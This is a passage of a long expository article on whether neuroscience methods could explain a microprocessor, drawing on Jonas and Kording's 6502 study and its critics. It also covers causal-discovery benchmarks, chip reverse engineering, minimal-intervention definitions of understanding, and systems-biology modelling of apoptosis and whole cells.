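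They blame much of the failure on the games, because starting one involves many operations at once. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. If a researcher could make the chip do nothing but add numbers she chose, a break in the carry path would spoil only sums that carry, just as the missing lever did in the cash register. She could work out what the damaged part does from the pattern of errors, but the first frame of a video game gives her no comparable pattern.

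### Transistors that seem to respond to brightness

Neuroscientists often try to find out what a neuron does by recording its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal, and plotting its tuning curve. Jonas and Kording copied this method by counting a spike whenever a transistor switched from off to on. For each transistor, they added up the spikes in the 100 time steps before a pixel appeared on the screen and plotted the total against the pixel's brightness. They used Space Invaders because it sampled the available brightness levels most evenly.

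A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some responded most to one level, with a single smooth peak, and others had more complicated curves. The researchers knew the circuit, and none of the five transistors whose curves they published was directly related to the pixel's brightness. In a visual area of the brain, cells with similar tuning would be good candidates for representing brightness.

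They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. For instance, a program might run one set of instructions while it draws a dark background and another while it draws bright figures. Any transistor that was busier during the second set would appear tuned to bright pixels, even if it only helped count lines on the screen. The curve would accurately describe the transistor's activity but would not explain what the transistor was for. The same problem arises with neurons, since a neuron can be tuned to a property because it helps calculate that property or because it lies before or after the calculation.

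Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves may be more informative in brains, where areas are arguably more modular than on the chip. They add that this modularity may be an illusion, because researchers who examine a brain area closely often find cells with very different responses.

### Weak correlations that add up

Jonas and Kording also analyzed a group of 64 transistors with close to average activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. At each moment, they recorded which of the 64 were firing, a pattern that neuroscientists call a spike word. For most pairs, whether one transistor was firing was a very poor predictor of whether the other was, which suggests that the transistors work independently.

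They tested the suggestion by shuffling the data to remove any coordination between transistors. If the transistors were independent, shuffling would not have changed the distribution of the number of spikes per word. The distribution changed greatly, so the transistors were strongly coordinated as a group even though pairs of them were not.

A little arithmetic makes the result less mysterious. If n units are equally variable and the average correlation between pairs is r, the variance of the number firing together is

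1 + (n − 1)r

times what it would be if they were independent. With 64 units and an average correlation of only 0.05, which is an illustrative figure, the variance is already more than four times as large. Weak links between pairs can therefore produce strong coordination in a group.

Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups, and researchers often hope to infer from it how neurons interact. But the transistors produced remarkably similar statistics with very simple interactions, so researchers cannot infer much from the pattern about the kind of interaction that produced it.

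### Rhythms and regions

Neuroscientists often record the combined activity of a small region instead of single cells. An electrode outside the cells picks up a local field potential, a voltage that many nearby cells contribute to. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of transistors around a point on the chip, giving nearer ones more weight, and smoothing the total over time. They did this for five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator.

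The signals looked a lot like brain recordings. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, and strength fell roughly according to a power law, in which each doubling of frequency divides the strength by the same factor. Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between order and disorder. Different regions of the chip also had their own rhythms, and researchers have suggested that such rhythms in the brain give clues to local computation and to communication between regions.

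For the chip, both interpretations are wrong, or at least very hard to defend. Engineers designed the 6502, and how it works can be explained without criticality. The rhythms may reflect steps that the chip repeats, but their particular frequencies and locations are side effects of the computation and reveal little about how information flows. The spectrum surprised Jonas and Kording, who had expected far more of the activity to fall at a few distinct frequencies. Neuroscientists often treat the frequencies in a recording as evidence about the biophysics of cells, but the chip's similarly broad spectrum came from a single kind of component, which weakens that inference.

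### Granger causality

The five signals also allowed the researchers to estimate which regions influence which. They used Granger causality, a test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. To test for an influence of region X on region Y, the researcher fits two models:

Y now = a weighted sum of Y's past values + error

Y now = a weighted sum of Y's past values + a weighted sum of X's past values + error

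If the second model predicts Y significantly better than the first, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. *Granger causality analysis for calcium transients in neuronal networks, challenges and improvements* gives the test in this form and assumes Gaussian error terms. Despite its name, the test measures prediction, and X can help to predict Y without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

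Jonas and Kording used a stricter, conditional version. As *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* explains, X must improve the prediction beyond what the past of the other recorded signals already provides. This removes false links that come from a shared influence, as long as that influence was recorded. The researchers used 100 one-millisecond stretches of activity from each game and included 20 past values of each signal.

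Some of the results were correct. The decoder does affect the status bits, and the registers do affect the accumulator, as the test indicated. The test also indicated that the decoder affects the registers, which is expected from the way the chip carries out instructions. These are successes for a method that uses only five blurred signals and never intervenes on the chip.

The test also produced errors. For Donkey Kong, it indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. For Pitfall, it showed no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although there is one. Jonas and Kording do not trace the causes, but the false link may come from a shared influence outside the five recordings, such as the instructions that both parts of the decoder receive. The test may have missed the real link because Pitfall rarely moved data from the accumulator to the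 registers during those short stretches.

The correct and incorrect results looked the same in the test's output. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart because they knew the right answer, but a neuroscientist who found the same arrows between brain regions would need other experiments to do so. Even a diagram with every arrow correct would leave most of the mechanism unexplained. It would show that the decoder affects the registers, but not how an instruction to add differs from an instruction to copy.

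### All the transistors at once

The last method used every transistor together. Their activity over 100,000 time steps forms a table of 351 million numbers, which nobody can interpret by looking at it. Jonas and Kording simplified it with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a sum of a few patterns:

activity of a transistor at a given moment ≈ the sum, over all patterns, of (the transistor's weight in the pattern) × (the pattern's strength at that moment)

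All the weights and strengths must be zero or more, so patterns can add to each other but cannot cancel. The algorithm adjusts them to minimize the total squared difference between the approximation and the real table. With six patterns, the approximation takes about 621,000 numbers, compared with 351 million in the table.

For Space Invaders, the six patterns rose and fell clearly and regularly. To interpret them, the researchers compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed one phase of the clock, another followed the opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal. So the method recovered three important signals from the activity of thousands of transistors, without any information about what the chip was for.

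This is probably the experiment's best result, but it doesn't explain what the chip does with its data. The clock determines when each step happens, and the read-write signal shows which way data is moving. In a preprint the year before, Jonas and Kording wrote that much cheaper recordings could probably have revealed these signals, since the signals affect the whole chip. They also needed their list of 25 known signals to identify the patterns. Without it, they might have recognised two alternating patterns as a clock, but would have found the read-write signal harder to identify.

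When a pattern in brain activity correlates with a variable, neuroscientists usually take it as evidence that the variable matters to the brain. The variables did matter on the chip, but knowing this explained almost nothing about the computation.

### Limits of the design

Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results, and they show the correlations with known signals that were particularly easy to interpret. Because both choices favour the method, they strengthen the evidence that it fails to explain the chip and weaken the evidence for its partial success.

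Other features of the design made it harder for the methods to succeed. The researchers simulated only the games starting up, so the data left out much of what the chip can do. They also could not control which instructions the chip carried out, and chose not to write simpler programs for it, partly because neuroscientists can't give an animal such a program. Their version of factorisation can only add patterns together, while transistors, like neurons, combine their inputs in more complicated ways. It also cannot represent a hierarchy such as transistors within gates within adders.

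The researchers used only methods they call "classic", the sort that graduate students learn, and newer ones might have done better. They also had to convert the chip's on and off states into spikes before they could use some of the methods, and this conversion may have distorted the data. They reply that spikes are a simplification in neuroscience too, because cells also affect each other in other ways.

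*What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, a set of slides for a talk about the project with Jonas, is more specific about which methods could be improved. For lesions, the slides propose running targeted instructions instead of a complex game, and switching transistors on as well as off. For tuning curves, they propose running many programs and relating the activity to instructions instead of pixels. Factorisation would need far more data from far more varied states, and the clustering algorithm would need a way to infer hierarchy. For field potentials and Granger causality, the suggestion is "No idea!" The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against some methods than others. Lesions and tuning curves failed at least partly because of what the chip was doing at the time, and better experiments might correct that.

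Jonas and Kording advise caution in applying these results to brains, because a neuron typically has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, brains do much more in parallel, and evolution produced them. However, they see little reason to expect the methods to give more meaningful results on a brain, a judgement that critics later disputed. The experiment itself establishes only that these methods can produce results that look like findings about a brain but whose natural interpretation is false.

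### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They had every transistor's state at every moment, so they do not blame a shortage of data. This conclusion was pointed because neuroscience was then investing heavily in larger recordings. They claim only that neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, not that they are incapable of understanding one.

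"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" proposes three remedies. The first is to design experiments that isolate one computation, such as having a chip do nothing but add. This is hard in animals because even a simple behaviour involves attention, several senses and much else.

The second is better theory, such as knowing in advance that chips contain adders. To find an adder, an investigator would also need to understand binary numbers and to control the inputs and outputs of one small region, much as neuroscientists study a slice of brain tissue in a dish. But Jonas and Kording doubt that theory alone will be enough. Guessing a model and testing it by experiment may work if the brain is simple, but if the brain is complex, there are so many possible models that this approach might never find the right one.

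The third remedy is better analysis, especially methods that search for hierarchy or combine data from several processors, as biologists combine data from several animals. Jonas and Kording recommend trying new methods first on the chip, where researchers can check the answer. A method that works on a chip might still fail on a brain, but they ask why anyone should trust a method on a brain if it fails on a simple processor.

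Jonas and Kording also pointed out that artificial neural networks present the same problem. Researchers had already tried having networks generate images and finding the inputs that most strongly activate different parts of them. In 2017, they acknowledged some progress with networks that classify images but considered more complex ones still completely opaque, even though people had built them. They suggested that the brain may be hard to understand for the same reason if it learns by anything like gradient descent, the usual training procedure for these networks.

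## Objections to the microprocessor study and later analyses of the chip

When Jonas presented the chip study at a workshop at MIT, some neuroscientists told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, as he recalled in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Most objections concern either the chip, which may be too unlike a brain, or the experiments, which a good neuroscientist might have designed differently.

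### Is the chip too unlike a brain?

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same chip and differ only in their instructions, which Jonas and Kording's methods did not examine. A brain stores what it learns in the connections between its cells, so lesions and recordings there could probe whatever makes one behaviour different from another.

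This objection explains some of the chip results. Nothing in the hardware is dedicated to Donkey Kong or to bright pixels, so any finding that a transistor was dedicated to either had to be wrong. If an animal has cells devoted to faces, the same experiments might find them. But Jonas and Kording were asking how the chip carries out instructions. The decoder, registers and adders that do this are in the hardware, and the methods did not explain them either.

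Sejnowski also pointed out that brains behave less predictably than chips, have more backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. These differences make brains harder to study, so they are no reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Jonas and Kording add that some of the chip's awkward features have parallels in the brain. The brain's modules can also switch their inputs and outputs, and some of its rhythms may act as clock signals.

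A neuroscientist develops a related objection in the blog essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* (an LLM is a large language model). Engineers build computers in layers and deliberately hide the workings of each layer from the others. An operating system can therefore run on different hardware, and transistor designers hardly need to think about video games. Nervous systems instead change gradually as their cells adjust how they connect and fire, and none of these changes can be catastrophically wrong. The essayist suspects that this process ties a brain's inner workings more closely to its surroundings. If so, comparing a part's activity with outside events would be reasonable in a brain, though pointless on a chip.

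The essayist's evidence includes brain cells that respond to one famous person and experiments that erase particular memories in animals. Artificial neural networks are another example, because training adjusts all their layers together. Researchers have found many units in these networks that they can interpret and use to steer the output.

The essayist offers this explanation as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. Bird and Layzell's oscillators show that it cannot be a general rule. Their program also adjusted whole circuits step by step and judged them only by their output, yet the engineers struggled to explain circuits of ten transistors. The oscillators only had to match one frequency, so perhaps gradual adjustment helps only when a system has to keep track of a varied environment, as a brain or a language model does.

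Even if the guess is right, it supports only a limited claim. The essayist thinks neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes change behaviour by changing them. But a full account of how a brain or language model produces its behaviour, as clear as our account of how a key starts an engine, is "surely not" available.

### Would better experiments have worked?

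In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer and colleagues object that what Jonas and Kording counted as behaviour, ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing, is only a fragment of activity. They also doubt that a complete recording of a real game would have helped, because without a hypothesis about the behaviour, researchers cannot tell which of the countless patterns in the data matter. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game's characters move, how players score points and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets those needs.

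Research on barn owls shows how well this approach can work. An owl in the dark has to tell whether a sound comes from its left or right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed a way to do this using the difference in the sound's arrival time at the two ears. Signals from the ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the detector that responds is the one whose left-hand path takes 100 microseconds longer. Its position in the row gives the sound's direction. Later experiments largely confirmed that owls' brains contain such delays and detectors. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anatomy and recordings would have led to such a full explanation without Jeffress's idea.

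However, gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so studying the task alone would not have shown which method an animal uses. Similarly, someone who studied Donkey Kong would learn that the system must add points to a score, and so would have a good reason to look for an adder. But a processor with a different design could run the same game, so studying the game would not show how the 6502 decodes an instruction.

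The charge that the study attacks a straw man is partly fair, because many neuroscientists start with a hypothesis and would not run every method on one set of recordings. But Jonas and Kording were mainly criticising the belief that larger datasets would be enough, and Jonas told Science News that the results should encourage researchers to look for testable theories. Krakauer and colleagues largely agree, and cite the chip study as evidence that intervening in a system is different from understanding how information flows through it.

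Another objection is that Jonas and Kording damaged transistors and recorded from them, but left out a powerful kind of experiment in which they would set the inputs of small groups of transistors and observe the outputs. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how this could work. The researcher first varies the voltages on one transistor to learn how it behaves, then does the same with a handful to identify a logic gate, and then moves up to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might give a description an electrical engineer would accept. However, it is hard to know which transistors to treat as a group. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

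### Learning to recognise cause and effect

Kording returned to the chip with a narrower question in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, where Wang and Kording (2022) asked whether an algorithm could learn to tell from recordings alone which transistors affect which. To check its answers, they first needed a list of the true causal links. The netlist could not provide one, because it shows which transistors are connected but not which one affects the other.

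They made the list by experiment. In simulation, they changed one transistor at a time and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run:

effect of i on j = average of |activity of j after changing i − activity of j in the undisturbed run|

They averaged over only half a clock cycle, so that the change had little time to spread through intermediate transistors. Any effect above zero counted as a causal link. They repeated the experiment in 320 stretches of activity, leaving out transistors that behaved identically to others. In the first stretch, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link.

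These experiments also showed that a transistor's influence changes from moment to moment. Changing transistor 452, which is linked to the clock, affected a large part of the chip at one point but few or almost no transistors at two earlier points. Changing transistor 134 affected nothing at the moment it was tested, although it is wired to other transistors. Lesioning or stimulating a part at one moment can therefore be a poor guide to what that part can do.

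Wang and Kording then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on pairs drawn from the first 1,755 transistors, recorded while the chip ran Donkey Kong. They gave it only recordings of the undisturbed chip as input and used the experimental results to label which pairs were causal. They tested it on the other 1,755 transistors, using stretches of activity left out of training, and compared it with four standard methods.

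| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The scores are average precision, which measures how many of the pairs a method ranks highest are causal. A perfect method scores 1. Random guessing scores about the same as the fraction of pairs that are causal, which was less than 0.01 in the first stretch. So the standard methods did much better than chance, but most of the links they would report are false.

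A more common measure, the probability that a method ranks a random causal pair above a random non-causal one, hides this weakness. On Donkey Kong, the standard methods scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on this measure, and the trained network scored 0.97. Suppose a method finds 270 of the 300 causal pairs and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 35,700. It would score well, but it would report 1,785 false links, so only about 13% of the links it reports would be real.

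The trained network did almost as well on the two games it had not seen as on Donkey Kong, which suggests that it learned something general about the chip. But it was trained on thousands of known links on the same chip, and neuroscientists rarely have anything comparable for a brain. On simulated brain scans, the same approach scored around 0.9 in most cases but did worse on three simulations that behaved unlike its training data. On the chip, Wang and Kording compared the approach only with fast methods that examine two transistors at a time, so their results provide little evidence about the conditional version of Granger causality that Jonas and Kording used.

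Even a perfect list of which parts affect which would not explain how the chip computes. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The list would describe both gates identically, because each input can affect the output in either gate. But switching one input of an AND gate changes the output only if the other input is 1, while switching one input of an OR gate changes it only if the other is 0. A researcher could discover this difference by recording the state of the second input each time she switched the first, but she would lose it if she reduced her results to a list of which parts affect which.

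### Why removing one part at a time misleads

Lesion experiments have the same weakness. Suppose a behaviour depends on two parts, A and B. In one system either part is enough, and in another both are necessary. In the table, 1 means the behaviour survives and 0 means it fails.

| Parts left working | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
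| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one has an effect of 0, and an investigator who makes only single lesions will conclude that neither part matters. If both parts are necessary, removing either has an effect of 1, and she will credit each part with the whole behaviour, so the total credit is twice what there is to explain.

Game theorists have a fairer way to share credit, called the Shapley value. It adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part contributes when it joins. If v is the behaviour with a given set of parts working, A's share is

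½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

When either part is enough, this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. When both are necessary, it gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. B's share is the same, so the credit adds up to 1 in both systems. But because the shares are identical, they can't be used to distinguish the two systems, as single lesions could.

The investigator can keep the distinction by calculating how the parts interact:

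v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

The result is −1 if the parts can replace each other and +1 if they need each other. This is useful, but it doesn't show what either part does. In Lazebnik's radio, the coil and the capacitor need each other to select a station, but the result would also be +1 if they needed each other to do something else.

In Li and colleagues' mice, the two halves of the motor cortex can replace each other. On the chip, any of the 1,565 transistors whose damage stopped no game could have had a similar backup. Testing every pair of transistors would take more than six million lesions for each game, and the number of possible combinations of the chip's 3,510 transistors has more than a thousand digits.

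In living animals, the effects recorded in the table can also change after the lesion. The effect recorded for the zebra finches' song region, for example, would depend on whether the investigator silenced it briefly or destroyed it, and on how long she waited before measuring.

### How engineers take an unknown chip apart

Hardware engineers regularly face a version of Jonas and Kording's problem when they take chips apart to detect counterfeits, find hidden sabotage or copy a competitor's design. In *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues describe an analyst who has a netlist of logic gates but no names, module boundaries or information about how the modules fit together. They are confident that an analyst with enough resources will always succeed, and think the real question is how long it takes.

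Such an analyst often starts by looking for words, the groups of bits that each hold one number. The bits of a register usually connect to the same neighbouring registers, so software can group them by their shared neighbours, sometimes using a likely word size such as eight bits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this research, describes this method and a related one for finding the parts that control the chip. Circuits that handle numbers tend to repeat the same structure for every bit, so a storage element whose inputs don't fit such a pattern probably belongs to the control logic.

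Adders are recognisable because each column passes a carry to the next. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), engineers analysed a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. They searched the netlist for chains of carry gates and added the surrounding logic to produce candidates for adders and counters. They also identified by hand 615 gates in five interfaces of known types. The interfaces were useful starting points because an interface often contains the first or last register on data's path through the chip.

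The analyst then must check what a candidate does. For a one-bit adder, she can try all eight combinations of its three inputs and see whether the sum and carry are correct. Larger circuits are harder to check, partly because she doesn't know which wire corresponds to which input of the textbook version. Eight wires can be matched to eight inputs in 40,320 ways, and Fyrbiak and colleagues describe a template-based method that avoids trying them all.

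The claim that engineers keep every level of a computer separate needs qualifying. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) notes that a word-level structure may have been optimised together with other parts of the circuit, which can blur its boundaries. With the 6502, the analyst would also have to group transistors into gates first, because the chip's netlist lists transistors.

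Jonas and Kording's clustering algorithm also started from a netlist, but it found groups of transistors without showing what they did. Engineers recover registers and adders from similar data, often without recordings of the chip's activity. This suggests that the wiring data contained enough information to find the chip's modules, but that the algorithm did not use the knowledge needed to interpret it. Engineers know that chips store numbers in words, that adders pass carries and that designers reuse standard interfaces.

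The comparison is imperfect because engineers also use different procedures, such as testing a candidate's function directly, and rely on a great deal of skilled human work. But obfuscation, the practice of disguising a chip's structure to protect it, provides further evidence that prior knowledge matters. According to Fyrbiak and colleagues, each new disguise gives analysts a new problem, and once they have broken it they can use the experience on later chips.

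In *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) likewise concludes that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Seol proposes that the arrangement of cells in different areas of the cortex could supply such a theory for the brain, but accepts that anatomy can only narrow down the possible computations. A chip analyst can do more because she has textbooks that describe the circuits she is likely to find. Neuroscientists occasionally have similar descriptions, such as Jeffress's proposal for the owl, but not for most of the brain.

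### Understanding as the smallest effective change

The engineers' success leaves open how to tell when someone has understood a system. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes a stricter version of Lazebnik's repair test. It treats a system as a network of nodes that update step by step, and defines an intervention as changing what one node computes at one step.

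The investigator may examine the whole network, but must then write a program of at most M bits. Given a desired change in the system's behaviour, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or report that no set of L or fewer interventions would. It may test at most Q sets before answering.

Requiring the smallest set stops the investigator from replacing the whole system with one that behaves as desired. The limit on trials stops her from swapping parts until something works, and the limit on the program's length stops her from storing the result of every possible intervention. Gurushankar and Grover consider a short program evidence of understanding because it has to summarise how the system works.

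One of their examples is a small communication network that delivers two bits, a and b, to each of two receivers. One receiver gets a directly and the other gets b. A shared middle link carries a single bit that is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. The first receiver can therefore work out that b = 0 if it has a = 1 and the middle link carries 1. Altering one receiver's direct link changes only that receiver's output, while altering the middle link changes both outputs.

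This example also shows a weakness in the definition. There are only three possible requests, so a program could pass by storing three answers, without representing how the receivers combine their bits. A program needs real understanding to meet the length limit only when there are far more possible requests than answers it has room to store.

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general procedure can reverse engineer every system in this sense if the nodes can hold infinitely many values and the procedure is allowed no trials. If such a procedure existed, someone could ask it which interventions would give a computer program a certain behaviour. If it answered that none were necessary, the program must already behave that way. The procedure could therefore determine whether any program had that behaviour, which is impossible by Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science.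 The proof does not apply to the 6502 or any other machine with a finite number of states, although a search through those states could still take far too long.

Their discussion of the brain's reward network shows more clearly why the operation matters. They imagine a region with a "hotspot" that strengthens the response to a reward and a "coldspot" that weakens it. The region sends signals to two other areas, and a doctor wants both signals at a certain level. Suppose the hotspot's activity is 10 and the desired level is 6.

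If both signals equal the hotspot's activity minus the coldspot's, the doctor can set the coldspot to 4 with a single intervention on its input. If the second signal is instead the hotspot's activity divided by the coldspot's, the coldspot has to supply 4 for the first signal and about 1.67 for the second, which may take two interventions. In both versions, more activity in the hotspot raises the signals and more in the coldspot lowers them. The doctor therefore could not work out which treatment to use from an experiment that recorded only the direction of each effect.

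Gurushankar and Grover report that neuroscientists know a lot about which parts of the real reward network respond to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, but don't know what functions those parts compute. Clinicians have nevertheless implanted electrodes to treat extreme cases of depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, addiction and obesity.

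## The historical record: what biology has explained and repaired since 2002

Lazebnik expected biologists to keep gathering facts without understanding them until they had a formal, quantitative language. Jonas and Kording doubted that larger datasets would be enough to explain a brain. Since 2002, biologists have written equations for cell death, simulated a whole bacterium and mapped the connections of an entire fly brain, so both claims can now be compared with this record.

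The historical record is a weak test. Nobody assigned one group of biologists to use equations and a similar group to use only the older methods, and over the same years microscopes and computers improved and budgets grew. Famous projects are also easier to find than ones that came to nothing. Case histories can show that a certain kind of knowledge was enough for a particular explanation or repair, but not how often it is enough.

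### Why cells die at different times

By 2008 biologists in Lazebnik's field had identified most of the components of one route to apoptosis. The protein TRAIL binds to receptors on the cell's surface, and some time later enzymes called effector caspases take the cell apart. Albeck, Burke and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling a Snap-Action, Variable-Delay Switch Controlling Extrinsic Cell Death*, filmed this in HeLa cells, a common laboratory line of human cancer cells. The delay before the caspases became active ranged from 1 to 15 hours, depending on the dose of TRAIL. Once active, they finished their work in about 20 to 30 minutes at any dose.

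The parts list gave the order of events, but it did not explain why the wait varied so much when the ending did not. TRAIL switches on the enzyme caspase-8, which cuts the protein Bid. Cut Bid activates the protein Bax, and Bax molecules join to form pores in the cell's mitochondria unless the protein BCL-2 stops them. The protein Smac escapes through the pores and disables XIAP, which has been blocking the effector caspases.

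Albeck and his colleagues in Peter Sorger's group at Harvard wrote an equation for each step. When molecules A and B bind, for example, the rate is

r = k[A][B],

where [A] and [B] are their concentrations and k is a constant for how readily they react. The full model has 58 kinds of molecule and 70 rate constants. The researchers took values from earlier publications where they could and adjusted the rest until the simulation matched their measurements, which included cells with too much or too little of particular proteins. Cutting a protein's amount to between a fifth and a twentieth often had a different effect in the simulation from removing it entirely. A catalogue of knockouts would have missed this, just as it missed the drifted capacitor in the radio.

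In the model, the wait is mostly the time caspase-8 needs to produce more active Bax than BCL-2 can bind. The wait ends suddenly because almost no pores form until BCL-2 is used up, and then about 100 pores are enough to release more than 100,000 molecules.

The researchers tested several of the model's predictions. If caspase-8 sets the length of the wait, partly blocking caspase-8 should lengthen it. At a high dose of TRAIL, an inhibitor lengthened the wait from 2.1 to 3.3 hours. The model also predicted that the mitochondria would empty as soon as the first pores formed, and that pores would keep forming long afterwards. Under the microscope, the release peaked within about a minute of the first visible clusters of Bax, and new clusters appeared for another 20 to 30 minutes. A prediction about the ratio of XIAP to the molecules that neutralise it was less well supported, because the researchers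 could not confirm the key result with a second set of reagents.

Several earlier models had explained the sudden ending by feedback, in which active caspases help activate more caspases. Albeck and colleagues interrupted the main feedback loops by reducing the cells' supply of Smac, and the mitochondria still released their contents just as fast. But a later model, in *Predictive model identifies strategies to enhance TSP1-mediated apoptosis signaling*, produces a similar all-or-none death with feedback amplifying the last step. Matching the observed behaviour is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, and the stronger evidence in HeLa cells came from reducing Smac.

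Even genetically identical cells in the same dish die at different times. *Fractional killing arises from cell-to-cell variability in overcoming a caspase activity threshold* reports that newly born sister cells die at very similar times, but within one or two divisions their descendants' death times are no more alike than those of any two cells in the dish. A stable genetic difference would not fade so quickly. Spencer, Sorger and colleagues had proposed a better explanation in 2009, that sisters start with similar amounts of each protein and the amounts then drift apart. This accounts for the spread of death times, but a researcher would need to know the amounts of several proteins in a particular cell to predict when it will die.

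The model needed enough XIAP to block the caspases during the wait, but little enough for Smac to neutralise it afterwards, so it worked only after careful adjustment. Albeck and colleagues took this as a sign that cells also regulate the process in ways nobody had yet discovered. Lazebnik had argued that formal descriptions would be useful because they expose such gaps. Nobody could have written the equations without the parts list, but the explanation of the timing depended on rates and amounts.

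### A drug from a single target

Understanding this pathway did not turn TRAIL into a successful treatment. *Modeling Dynamics of Cell-to-Cell Variability in TRAIL-Induced Apoptosis Explains Fractional Killing* reports that TRAIL was tested in dozens of clinical trials because it kills tumour cells selectively, but that the treatments usually had limited effect. Some cells survive even a saturating dose, and the survivors temporarily resist a second one.

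Venetoclax, the best-known drug to come out of apoptosis research, came from the search for a single "target", an approach Lazebnik mocked. In the 1980s researchers found the gene for BCL-2 at a chromosome break common in one type of lymphoma, then discovered that the protein keeps cells alive. Chemists later designed a molecule to fit the groove where BCL-2 holds proteins that promote cell death. An earlier version also blocked a related protein that blood platelets need, so they redesigned it. US regulators approved venetoclax in 2016 for some patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer whose cells typically contain a lot of BCL-2.

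This is a real repair, and it did not require a simulation of the whole pathway. In that sense the drug's developers bypassed the kind of understanding Lazebnik wanted. But they had much more than a parts list, because they knew one part very well. They knew what BCL-2 does, which proteins it holds and the shape of the groove that holds them.

Lazebnik had allowed for successes like this with his example of the burnt cylinder, a single abnormal part. He seems to have underestimated how valuable they could be, since one such part can matter a great deal to patients. But the approach has limits, since some cancers resist venetoclax by relying on proteins related to BCL-2.

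### A shared language for models

Biologists have also built much of the formal language Lazebnik asked for. The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) is a standard file format for a model's equations, amounts and rate constants, which lets researchers run the same model in different programs. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, count about 280 software tools that support it, but say modellers are split over whether to use such formats.

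A companion standard for diagrams, the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN), appeared in 2009. It replaces the all-purpose arrow with fixed symbols. For example, a line ending in a bar means inhibition, and a line ending in a circle means catalysis. Albeck and colleagues had drawn their network in an earlier notation of this type. These diagrams are less informative than the engineer's because they show which reactions occur but not how fast, so a reader still needs the equations for the rates.

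Tiwari and colleagues checked whether the equations in published models work. They tried to recreate at least one main simulation result from each of 455 models from 152 journals, using different software from the original.

| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced from the published description | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after the checkers corrected errors | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with help from the original authors | 13 | 3% |
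| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

Many of the errors were small. Authors had put a minus sign in place of a plus, written 0.01 instead of 0.001, or confused units that differ by a factor of a thousand. Others had left out rate constants or starting amounts. When the checkers asked authors for help with 90 models, 27 replied.

Using the standard format, SBML, made little difference. Authors had supplied 66 of the models in SBML, and 37 of those (56%) worked directly, compared with 196 of the other 389 (50%). SBML specifies where each number in a model goes, but a file can follow the format and still contain wrong numbers.

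The sample was not random, and Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is higher, because the staff who chose the models were less likely to pick ones that looked unreproducible at first sight. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* repeats a much higher failure rate of more than 95% in over 1,200 models, but that figure comes from a personal communication and deserves little weight.

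The audit is evidence against the idea that biology's main problem was the lack of a formal language. Even a model that reproduces its published graph may describe the cell incorrectly. But the checkers could find these mistakes only because the claims were exact. Nobody could run a similar check on the vague verbal claims Lazebnik complained about.

### Simulating a whole cell

In 2012 Karr and colleagues published the first model that arguably covered nearly all the molecules in a cell. They modeled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model has 1,900 parameters, drawn from more than 900 publications. It is a clear example of a mechanistic model that relied heavily on descriptive work.

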